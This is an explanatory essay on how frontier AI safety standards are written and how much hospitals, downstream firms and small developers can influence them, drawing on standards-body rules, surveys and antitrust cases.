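# Whether downstream deployers and small developers can shape frontier AI safety standards

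## What frontier AI safety standards are and whom they affect

Frontier AI safety standards are documents that set out how companies should find and limit severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are models helping people make biological weapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, do most of the drafting. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Far more organisations adapt or deploy the models or build smaller ones, but how much they can influence the standards is much less clear.

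A downstream developer builds a product on someone else's model or modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers or the public. A small developer trains its own models with far fewer resources than a frontier developer. One company can be two of these at once. An "under-resourced party" is anyone whom a standard affects but who lacks the money, staff or expertise to take part fully in writing it. A village clinic and an international bank may both be deployers, but only the clinic is under-resourced.

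Far more organisations use frontier models than publish safety policies for them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers use and modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. At the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks from their models.

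### Four kinds of document

ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use this definition rather than a broader one that would include any influential rules from experts. Under the narrower definition, the earliest frontier AI safety documents do not count as standards.

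A frontier safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version compared, is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise the policy afterwards.

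Industry groups add voluntary guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, issues technical reports, and the engineering consortium MLCommons issues benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, report that such material often serves much the same purpose as a formal standard, and that this overlap helps explain why few companies adopt formal standards.

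Standards bodies draft and approve formal consensus standards under set procedures. They often sort participants into interest categories, such as producer and user, and balance seats or votes between these categories. Work on such a standard for frontier AI has only just begun. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to a project at INCITS, a US standards body for information technology.

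The fourth kind has legal backing. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that declines must show compliance some other way. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a study of hiring software, faults this for leaving such providers wide discretion over what they share. California's SB 53 instead requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework.

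These documents influence one another. METR's side-by-side comparison of passages shows that capability thresholds, which companies adopted voluntarily from 2023, reappear in the EU code as tiers of systemic risk and in SB 53 as thresholds for catastrophic risk. So a hospital or start-up that joined only when a public process opened probably found the basic design already in place.

### From the frontier developer to the hospital

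Suppose a frontier developer sells access to a model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that summarises patient records and flags patients who may be getting worse, and a hospital buys the tool.

The frontier developer has nearly complete control over the model because it holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can retrain the model, alter its safeguards and test it at any stage. Under agreements of May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and the companies may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing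 agreements*. The hospital's requests run on servers belonging to the frontier developer or a cloud company, so the fullest technical logs are there, subject to any contractual limits on keeping them.

The software firm can do much less. It can send the model test cases, log what passes through its own product, rewrite its instructions to the model and, where the frontier developer offers this, fine-tune through the API, but it cannot inspect or repair the weights. Williams and colleagues argue that a downstream developer may therefore weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, and may then be unable to fix them. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets eroded models' safety training. The frontier developer cannot foresee every modification. An upstream update may also change the tool's answers when neither the firm nor the hospital has changed anything.

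Firms that build on an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, are better placed to show that their products meet the AI Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* gives examples of the evidence a firm could collect for this purpose, and some of them, such as an analysis of which features of a CV drive a candidate's score, require an open model. But under the Act, the firm that puts a high-risk system on the market is responsible for its conformity assessment, even when the central component is another company's closed model. Under an amendment summarised by the law firm Cooley, those duties now begin in August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

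Once the tool reaches the hospital, staff test it mostly by watching its outputs. The hospital can decide who uses the tool and whether a clinician must confirm its flags, and it can switch the tool off. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026), 74% of hospitals have multiple teams assessing predictive AI. But the association adds that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff, and that vendors treat some elements of their algorithms as proprietary, which makes flaws hard to find. The hospital's access to logs depends on its contract, and clinicians are unsure what to ask for. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of physicians' experiences, records questions about who would hold AI-generated data, how long the vendor would keep it and which third parties could access it.

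Liability is the least clear part. Chua, McMahon and Kos (2026), in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, tabulate the terms that AI companies set for their general-purpose assistants. Anthropic's terms cap its liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100, and OpenAI's cap its liability at the greater of twelve months' fees or $100. These are consumer terms, and a hospital would have its own contract, so they indicate little more than the companies' starting position. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, separates legal liability from the clinician's duty to check, the hospital's duty to oversee and the vendor's duty to maintain, and finds all of them under-specified. In one case it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, yet responsibility for twelve missed diagnoses remained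 unclear.

### How a frontier standard reaches everyone else

Frontier standards are not addressed to the software firm or the hospital, but they still affect both, most directly through contract terms. Anthropic's terms, as Chua and colleagues summarise them, require developers of health products to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that AI was involved. Google's forbid developers to let users apply the service for clinical purposes. Both sets of terms bind firms to a frontier developer's judgement about safe use, which those firms may have had no part in forming. The AI Act tries to reduce this imbalance by providing for written agreements on the information and technical access that downstream firms need, and it asks the EU's AI Office to recommend model contract terms. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, those terms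 have yet to appear, so a small firm has to bargain without them against a far stronger supplier.

Documentation is another route, but a narrow one. Under the Act, regulators get the detailed file, including training methods and the reasons for key design choices. Downstream firms get a subset, and the code of practice largely keeps to that division. The division protects trade secrets and reflects regulators' supervisory role, but it leaves the firm that must prove its product safe with less information than the regulator. Satisfaction with transparency also seems to fall with distance from the model. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people and found that 53% of AI builders thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, against 28% of end-users. The builders included product teams that integrate AI into products,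 and the end-users were individuals, so the survey is only suggestive about hospitals.

Customers can also use purchasing requirements to influence their suppliers. In some industries, a few dominant buyers refuse suppliers who lack a particular certificate, so the suppliers get certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this would work as well for AI, because so many sectors use the same models that no group of buyers has much influence over the developers. Even so, the American Hospital Association favours a voluntary certificate, based on industry standards, that hospitals could ask vendors for, partly because some hospitals cannot vet every product themselves.

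Insurance could work in a similar way if insurers made cover, or its price, depend on following a standard. There is little evidence of this. The hospitals' association reports that cybersecurity premiums have risen as attacks on subscription software have grown, so hospitals are paying for the risk, but that is not evidence that insurers enforce any frontier standard.

Standards have the most force when laws refer to them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, lets anyone who follows it be presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act depends heavily on these standards. In 2026, legislators postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027, mainly because the standards were late, according to Cooley.

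### What deployers and small developers want

It is tempting to treat deployers and small developers as one excluded group with one set of wishes. They often want opposite things.

Deployers tend to want information and assurance. The American Hospital Association argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing soundness of their products, and it asks for standards with performance metrics, evaluation thresholds and a duty to report performance to users. These requirements all fall on vendors, and small developers tend to want fewer of them. At a start-up roundtable in June 2026, one founder complained of attempts to use regulation "to create a wider barrier of entry" (Axios, 2026). A start-up lobby group sponsored the event, so the complaint was to be expected, but the argument behind it is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic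 already have the lawyers and security teams, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, while a company of ten people would have to hire them.

Deployers and small developers would disagree about one American rule on health software. The federal rule, finalised in late 2023, requires developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 items about each predictive AI tool, covering how they built, validated and maintain it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The disclosure is called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) likens it to a nutrition label. In January 2026 the health department proposed dropping the requirement. Healthcare Dive reports that officials call it a significant burden on developers. The hospitals' association supported much of the wider proposal but opposed dropping the model card requirement,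 according to TechTarget.

The officials were speaking of developers in general, and the rule does not cover frontier models as such. Still, the same disagreement would arise if a frontier standard required every model provider to give business customers its test results and advance notice of changes. A hospital would support that requirement, and a small developer would ask for an exemption. Exempting small developers is the usual compromise, but it would not satisfy the hospital, because a wrong prediction is just as dangerous to the patient whoever sold the software.

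A company's position in the supply chain predicts which rules it wants better than its size does, but only roughly. Small firms that build on other companies' models also want strict duties, provided those duties fall on other companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, complained in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that a firm working through an API has no access to the training data and so could not meet some of the AI Act's proposed requirements. In December 2023, in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, it welcomed deregulation for small model developers and called for outside assessment of the dominant ones. Deployers do not always ask for more rules, however. Lufthansa and Siemens Energy joined the founders of the European model developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs in a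 2025 letter, reported by BeBeez, that sought a two-year pause on the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

### What counts as influence

A claim that smaller parties shaped a standard can therefore mean that they could join the process, that they took part, that the text changed because of them, or that the change survived in practice.

Membership rules and fees usually determine whether an organization can join a standards committee. Showing that it influenced a standard requires evidence of work done, such as comments filed or drafts written, and being listed as a participant is not enough. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists Kaiser Permanente, a large American hospital and insurance group, and the tractor maker John Deere among the participants in the AI committee. This shows that deployers, at least rich ones, can join, but not whether either company has ever changed the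 text of a standard.

Answering the third question requires comparing drafts and checking whether someone more powerful wanted the same edit, but the records are often missing. Roberts and Ziosi turned to interviews partly because many standards bodies publish little about who proposed or helped draft a standard, and because no public dataset shows who adopts which standards. The lack of adoption data also makes the fourth question hard to answer, because a clause has no effect beyond the document if nobody follows it.

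Even a binding clause can be short-lived. The model card disclosure requirement became final in late 2023, and by February 2026 hospitals were writing to ask the government to keep it, although it was already in force.

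## How money, staff and status become influence over a standard

Most people who write formal standards do so on their employer's time. At the end of 2009, the international bodies ISO and IEC together had roughly 60,000 individual participants. Most came from industry, and their firms covered the cost, according to Büthe and Mattli's *Standards for global markets* (2010). A company that wants a say must therefore spare someone from other work, often for years.

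### What a seat costs

Suppose a company assigns one expert to spend a fifth of their working time on a standards committee for three years. If the expert costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, and works 250 days a year, each day costs $1,000. The 150 days spent on the committee therefore cost $150,000. Two trips a year at $5,000 each add $30,000, for a total of $180,000. This excludes membership fees and the time of the colleagues and lawyers who read the drafts.

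The annual cost of $60,000 is 3% of revenue, or eleven days' sales, for a firm with revenue of $2 million a year. A frontier developer with an assumed revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about 40 seconds. Sending five people at half time would cost it about seven minutes' revenue a year.

Money is only part of a small firm's disadvantage. In a firm of ten, the person who knows enough to argue about a testing clause is probably also the person who keeps the product running.

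The 150 days would be spread unevenly over the life of the standard. The split below is illustrative, not measured, and excludes travel.

| Stage | Days | Labour cost | What the participant can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 10 | $10,000 | What the standard will cover |
| First draft | 50 | $50,000 | Structure, definitions and the wording that others must argue against |
| Comments | 25 | $25,000 | Individual clauses |
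| Resolution of comments | 45 | $45,000 | Which comments change the text |
| Ballot | 5 | $5,000 | Whether the text passes |
| Interpretation | 15 | $15,000 | What disputed words mean once the standard is in use |

A firm that had the resources only to comment on the draft and vote would do a fifth of the work, but it would join after other people had settled the scope and written the text.

### The proposal and the first draft

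ISO and IEC committees decide the scope and basic principles of a standard early and the details later. They cannot reopen earlier decisions unless members reject the whole draft. So a hospital that wants a standard to cover updates to a model already in use needs to get this into the proposal. If the scope covers only testing before release, the committee can set aside a later comment about updates, even a sensible one.

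A firm can't object to a proposed standard unless it knows about it. In 2001 and 2002 Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About 32% responded, giving 1,385 observations. More than 11% of the European firms, but fewer than 7% of the American ones, typically heard of a new international standard during informal planning. By the public enquiry, the last point when a firm could affect the technical content, 83% of European firms knew about the standard, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms.

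Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how standards bodies are organised. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes news down to firms and assembles a single national position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies, which treat news of international work as a benefit for their own members. American firms often complained about paying fees to all the bodies in their industry. Their wealth did not make up for this fragmented system, and they reported more often than European firms that the first proposal for an international standard differed from their current practice.

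When asked why they had succeeded in changing a specification, 73% of American firms and 79% of European firms rated early involvement as important or very important. These are self-reports, and managers who have spent years on committees have some incentive to believe the time mattered. But firms that took part more often also reported getting the outcome they wanted more often.

In the survey, Büthe and Mattli found that a firm's size had no effect on whether or how often it took part in standard-setting, once they controlled for factors such as exports, the cost of switching to the proposed standard and employees' earlier committee work. This is evidence that a small exporter with a lot at stake will take part. But the result may understate the effect of size, because large firms are more likely to have employees with committee experience, which the analysis controlled for.

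Whoever writes the first draft of a standard after a proposal passes has an advantage, because the committee will mostly amend that draft and seldom replace it. To change a clause, an opponent has to notice it, draft an alternative and find support, while the drafter only has to defend the existing text. Consensus rules add to this advantage because ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition", so wording stays in if nobody has time to fight it.

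The first draft of a standard often comes from whoever has already built something. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer organisation that writes technical standards for the internet, based HTTP/2, an update to the protocol that carries web pages, on Google's SPDY. The Living Library's *Politics, Public Goods, and Corporate Nudging in the HTTP/2 Standardization Process* summarises an analysis of the working group's emails. The analysis criticised the result and recommended more public consultation. Starting from an existing protocol was a reasonable choice, but a small firm that wanted a different design would have had to develop a rival protocol. Frontier developers had a similar head start on the EU code of practice, which took up their capability thresholds.

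Drafting may also give a small participant with time to spare its best chance of influence. *Who influences standardisation processes?* (Ingvarson, 2025) describes almost a hundred meetings and other activities of international, European and Swedish groups working on risk management. Several groups were so short of help that they gave tasks to whoever volunteered, including people who wrote poorly. A company that offered such a group fifty days of competent drafting would probably get the job, but a small company would have difficulty finding that much time.

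If a class of companies is missing at this stage, the others can write the standard around their own products. In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, adopted a design standard that no foreign manufacturer's skis met. The committee had kept foreign manufacturers out of its meetings. The stated reason for the standard was that Japanese snow was different. The association withdrew it after the American and European governments took up the case, but by then the season's sales were effectively over.

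### Comments, the chair and the ballot

A comment is easy to send in but harder to write in a form that a committee has to take seriously. At ISO and IEC, members can overrule an objection that comes without a technical reason. A nurse who objects that a warning appears too late to be useful would need to propose a measurable limit, give some evidence for it, and supply replacement wording for the clause. A company with a standards department can do this for dozens of clauses at once.

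The best-known evidence on comments comes from US rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then issues a final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses influenced the content of the final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. This is stronger evidence than attendance because it concerns changes to the rules themselves. But businesses may have sent better information, about costs for example, in which case the agencies were right to use it. Companies also can't vote on a federal rule, whereas they may be able to vote on a standard.

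*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) found a similar pattern at a later stage, in more than 1,500 regulations sent to the White House's Office of Management and Budget for review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Smaller parties may have more influence if they comment together. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, an interviewer describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organisations. A joint comment from hospitals, software firms and patient groups might therefore influence an agency more than three separate ones.

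The committee then decides which comments to accept over a long series of meetings. Ingvarson saw participants pay more attention to views presented in person than to views that arrived by other means. Participants sometimes welcomed a technically sound proposal at first, but it failed later because nobody was there to campaign for it. Experienced members could also close a discussion by saying that another body had already covered the topic, even when this was not entirely true, and a newcomer would have had trouble challenging them.

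Ingvarson counted every contribution over 38 online meetings of an ISO task group that was considering whether to revise a well-known risk management standard. The 49 participants made 1,784 contributions. Five people made 46% of them and ten made 72%, so a committee of 49 may in practice be a much smaller group. Fluent English speakers contributed 2.4 times per meeting on average, and the others once. Ingvarson points out that people who speak often do not necessarily change the text, and that someone who says little may still draft an important clause.

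The chair has more power than any other participant at this stage. Chairs set the agenda, choose who speaks, end discussions and sum up what the group has agreed. They should be impartial, but some of the chairs Ingvarson observed opened a discussion by stating their own position. None of the bodies assessed its chairs after appointing them. Two groups could not replace chairs who had resigned, so a company willing to pay for someone's time may face little competition for the post. Büthe and Mattli add that people from rich countries hold the great majority of ISO and IEC committee chairs and secretariats, which gives them opportunities to set the agenda.

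The people who stay to the end are not always from large companies. Small private firms, often consultancies, were over-represented in some of Ingvarson's groups. *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (Morikawa and Morrison) found that corporations were under-represented in one of ISO's largest committees compared with the "standards industry", which is roughly the consultants, certifiers and standards bodies whose business is standards. A consultancy can earn back the cost of a seat by advising clients on the standard it helped to write. A small developer or a clinic usually has no such income, so consultants poorly represent small companies in general.

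Voting takes the least time, but a company willing to spend money can sometimes win a vote after losing the technical argument. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the US National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, alongside steel. The proposal still needed a majority vote at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance, and its leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and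 hand signals. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board concluded that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that it had in effect been lobbying governments, since governments adopt the code, and that US law protects lobbying from antitrust claims. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two.

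Rules that balance expert panels would not have saved the proposal, because the panel already supported it. The same trick would be harder at ISO or IEC, where each country has one vote in the final stages and a company has to persuade its national body first.

### After publication

People interpret the wording of published standards differently, so users write in to ask what a clause requires, and someone on the committee answers. This stage takes little extra work for a participant that already has people in the right posts.

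The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) required an automatic device to cut off the fuel when the water fell below the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a new entrant whose device included a time delay, won a major customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers case study *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011). Hydrolevel's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that officers of McDonnell & Miller met Hardin, a vice president of a large boiler insurer, at a hotel dinner and discussed how to send ASME's boiler committee a letter that looked routine and get an answer that would help them compete unfairly against Hydrolevel.

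Hardin chaired the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code, and James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was its vice-chairman. They helped draft the inquiry, which asked whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin as chairman, and he wrote the reply, which went out on ASME's stationery and implied that a delay was dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. Hydrolevel got the letter the following year from a former customer.

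Hydrolevel sued all three organisations, and the two companies settled. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, by six votes to three, because it had let volunteers act with its authority. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

Nobody had changed the wording of the boiler code, so a researcher comparing drafts would have found no influence. Frontier safety documents also leave plenty of room for interpretation. If a standard adopted Anthropic's weapons threshold, for example, somebody would have to decide how much help from a model counts as significant.

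Both lawsuits show that incumbents can use a standards body against a rival, but not how often this happens. A case reaches the Supreme Court only when the victim finds out, can afford to sue and has unusually good evidence.

### Why a thousand firms may send nobody

Suppose a clause requiring frontier developers to give notice before changing a model would be worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 downstream developers. Together they would gain $1 million, more than five times the $180,000 cost of sending an expert. But a firm that sent the expert alone would lose $179,000. If all of them split the cost, each would pay $180 and gain $820 overall. Each would do better still if the other 999 paid, because the clause would protect every firm whether or not it had contributed. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

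If the same clause would cost one frontier developer $500,000, that developer has half as much at stake as the thousand firms have together. But it can decide by itself to spend $180,000 opposing the clause, and if it wins, it is $320,000 better off. This can happen even if nobody on the committee is biased against small firms, and the members may never learn that the thousand firms exist.

The example favors the small firms by assuming that the expert gets the clause, which may not happen. If the chance of success were below 18%, the thousand firms should expect to lose money even if every firm paid its share.

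Olson observed that a member of the group with enough at stake may pay for everyone. A hospital chain that stood to gain $300,000 from advance notice would send an expert for its own benefit, and village clinics would benefit for free. The clinics benefit only while their interests match the chain's. The chain might settle for notice through its own account manager at the supplier, which would leave the clinics with nothing.

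In Olson's account, another solution is a private benefit that goes only to those who contribute. Some evidence suggests that standards meetings offer one. David Waguespack and Lee Fleming's *Scanning the Commons?* (2009) found that venture-funded start-ups in networking and data communications were more likely to go public or be acquired if they took part in the IETF. An earlier version, *Private Benefit from Public Good?* (2005), makes the comparison in terms of hazards, meaning the chance that a start-up that has not yet gone public or been acquired will do so in the next period.

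Attending meetings had the strongest effect. For start-ups that attended a lot, holding leadership posts had the next strongest. Winning the IETF's endorsement for the start-up's own technology made no significant difference after controlling for attendance. Successful start-ups may have more time for meetings, so Waguespack and Fleming also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from association, and the results held.

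This gives start-ups a reason to attend, but it is weak evidence of influence over standards. The measured benefit was a sale or a stock market listing, which a start-up could achieve through contacts and early news without changing any protocol. A public hospital would not have the same incentive, because it has no investors waiting for a sale.

### Whether large firms simply write better proposals

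Frontier developers have run more tests on the largest models than anyone else, so a committee that adopts their wording may be making a good choice. To test whether status itself matters, a researcher has to vary what people know about a proposal's author while keeping the proposal the same.

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which announces each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, clerks who were overloaded before meetings sometimes typed "et al." in place of authors' names, accidentally hiding those names from anyone who read only the email. The full list remained on the draft's front page, but many readers presumably went no further than the email, because the IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each.

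Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used these announcements to measure the effect of a well-known name. They counted an author as high-status if the author had ever chaired an IETF working group, a role a little like a journal editor's. Their main sample contained 3,719 drafts that authors had submitted on their own initiative. About 5.5% of these drafts reached publication when no author had been a chair and the announcement did not use "et al." A visible chair's name added 10 percentage points. Hiding that name behind "et al." reduced the advantage by 6.6 points, beyond the drop seen when "et al." appeared on drafts by less prominent authors, so about two-thirds of the advantage came from readers seeing the name. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters.

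The estimate depends heavily on 127 drafts in which the clerks had hidden a chair's name. When the analysis includes authors' earlier publications, the effect of hiding a chair's name disappears, and hiding a well-published author's name lowers the chance of publication instead. Readers may have been responding more to an author's track record than to the position of chair. Either way, names seem to have helped by attracting attention, because drafts that showed a chair's name were mentioned on more mailing lists.

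The results were different for 1,326 drafts from working groups, which often commission a document as part of a planned standard. Of these drafts, 47% were published, compared with 7% of the unsolicited ones. Chairs' drafts did better here too, but hiding their names made no difference. Simcoe and Waguespack infer that people rely less on names when they examine a proposal closely. But group members may already have known who was writing a draft they had asked for, in which case "et al." concealed nothing. This uncertainty matters because only working-group drafts can become formal IETF standards, while the clearest evidence for an effect of status comes from unsolicited drafts.

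Simcoe and Waguespack also tested whether prominent authors' drafts were judged more leniently. If so, their published documents should have been less useful on average and cited less by others. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more, patents cited it about equally, and the results for academic journals were inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that a familiar name was a fair guide to quality. Even if that is true on average, relying on names can leave an unknown engineer's good draft unread.

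Neither the survey of manufacturers nor the study of business comments measured the quality of what companies proposed, so the winners may have had better ideas. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises Büthe and Mattli's book *New Global Rulers*, which is based on a survey of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. They found that American interests tended to prevail in international accounting standards and European interests in product standards. They argue that each side won where its domestic institutions spread information early and helped it speak with a single voice. This pattern makes better ideas less likely as a full explanation, because Americans would have to have had the better ideas about accounting and Europeans the better ideas about products.

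A standard's quality also depends on who has to use it. Citations show how useful other engineers and researchers found a document, but deployers may need something different. A frontier developer could propose the most rigorous testing clause, and the resulting test reports might still not help a rural hospital decide whether to switch off an AI tool.

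## The industry-led bodies writing frontier standards and who can join them

A rural hospital that wants test reports it can use must first find out who decides what the reports contain. In the United States, it could turn to an association of frontier developers, a formal standards committee, or a self-regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Only the committee would admit the hospital today, and a seat on it carries less power than it seems to.

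### From company policy to draft standard

The main ideas in frontier standards started as company policies. In late 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on such policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new laws increasingly build such frameworks into reporting requirements.

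The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, turns company policies into shared guidance. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists six reports published between July 2024 and June 2025, on topics such as what a framework should contain, where to set thresholds and how to assess a model's capabilities. The Forum relies heavily on its members' staff for this work. It also consults researchers, policymakers and organisations that have written or applied safety frameworks, but a hospital would not obviously fit any of these groups.

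Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is narrower still, because it is limited to developers of frontier models. The Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, judged by common benchmarks or by tests for high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, a company's model would have to beat every model in wide use since December 2025 or earlier. The Forum deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art, so a developer some months behind the leaders could meet it. A company that only builds on someone else's model could not, whatever its size, and neither could a small developer whose best model does one specialised job. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board.

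The formal standard, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* (project INCITS 594202x), is further behind. It should cover every stage of risk management. ANSI, which accredits US standards bodies, invited participants in June 2026 with an announcement that included an endorsement from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. ANSI also scheduled him to moderate a public session on the subject in July.

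*Accelerating the Digital Economy* (ANSI, 2026) reports that speakers at that conference discussed whether capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model, and how) could substitute for data that does not yet exist. They also discussed how to certify systems that keep changing after release, which matters more to a hospital whose vendor may update a model without notice. The AI speakers came from Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, NIST, the Forum, UC Berkeley and the security industry, and none came from an organisation that mainly deploys AI. The speaker list is evidence of who leads the public discussion, but it does not show who is writing the standards.

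### What a seat at INCITS gives

INCITS accepts any organisation or individual that signs an agreement and pays the fees, according to its *Apply for Membership*. Fees can differ between committees. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists one committee's annual rates: $8,500 for companies with revenue above $10 million, $5,000 for smaller companies, and $2,500 for universities, consumer groups and charities. If the AI committee charges about the same, the firm in the earlier example, with revenue of $2 million, would pay $5,000 a year on top of the $60,000 for its expert's time and travel. Waiving the fee would cut its total cost by less than 8%.

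INCITS does grant waivers. Under its published rules (INCITS, 2021), the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, the technology companies' trade association that runs INCITS, makes the final decision. Staff tell only the applicant the result, so outsiders cannot check how often small organisations get a waiver. INCITS took comments on revised rules until January 2026, so some of the details that follow may have changed.

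Each organisation has one vote on a committee, so a clinic's vote counts as much as Microsoft's. A new member attends one meeting without a vote, then gains one by signing, paying and attending one of the next two meetings. In a newly formed committee or task group, everyone who attends the first or second meeting can vote. If INCITS creates a task group for the frontier project, a small firm would benefit from attending one of its first two meetings.

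Keeping the vote takes more effort. A member that misses two meetings out of three gets a warning, and if it misses the next one it becomes an advisory member. Advisory members can attend meetings and read documents but not vote. Similar rules apply to postal ballots. A ten-person company could easily lose its vote this way during a product launch.

The committee's work is advisory, and INCITS's Executive Board must approve the result of its vote. Board members keep their votes even if they never attend. Joining the Board also costs money, including for the government. In a June 2026 notice listed by Govly (2026), NIST announced that it intended to buy a one-year INCITS membership that included a Board seat.

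INCITS applies its balance rules to the Board, but the committee writes the draft. Each applicant for the Board declares an interest category. By ANSI's traditional test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a body dealing with safety-related standards, or more than half for other standards. But INCITS splits producers into three categories (hardware, software, and both) and puts users in one. On a hypothetical board of 30, producers could hold 27 seats, nine in each category, without any category exceeding a third.

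INCITS would have to seek out missing interests if its Board failed the test, but the hypothetical board passes. There is also no requirement to investigate dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

 

A consultant must also declare that no organisation with a vote is paying for its participation, which blocks one way of buying extra votes. Small firms outside INCITS could still share the cost of a consultant if they were themselves eligible to join. An industry consortium gets its own vote even if its representative works for a company that already has one, so a frontier developer could in effect be represented twice.

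Outsiders can see the draft only during public review, so a firm that doesn't join can only comment late. A committee can open most of its other papers by a two-thirds vote, but not the draft.

Deployers have some presence on INCITS's AI committee. Besides Kaiser Permanente and John Deere, the 42 participants INCITS listed in April 2024 included Visa, the hiring-software company HireLogic and the non-profit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but by November 2025 Google supplied the vice-chair, Microsoft the international representative and Accenture the secretary, according to INCITS's *AI*. The chair, Rohit Israni, runs his own company, CertientAI. The Executive Board appoints chairs after a confidential advisory ballot of the committee, and candidates need a statement from their management accepting the extra work and expense.

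### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

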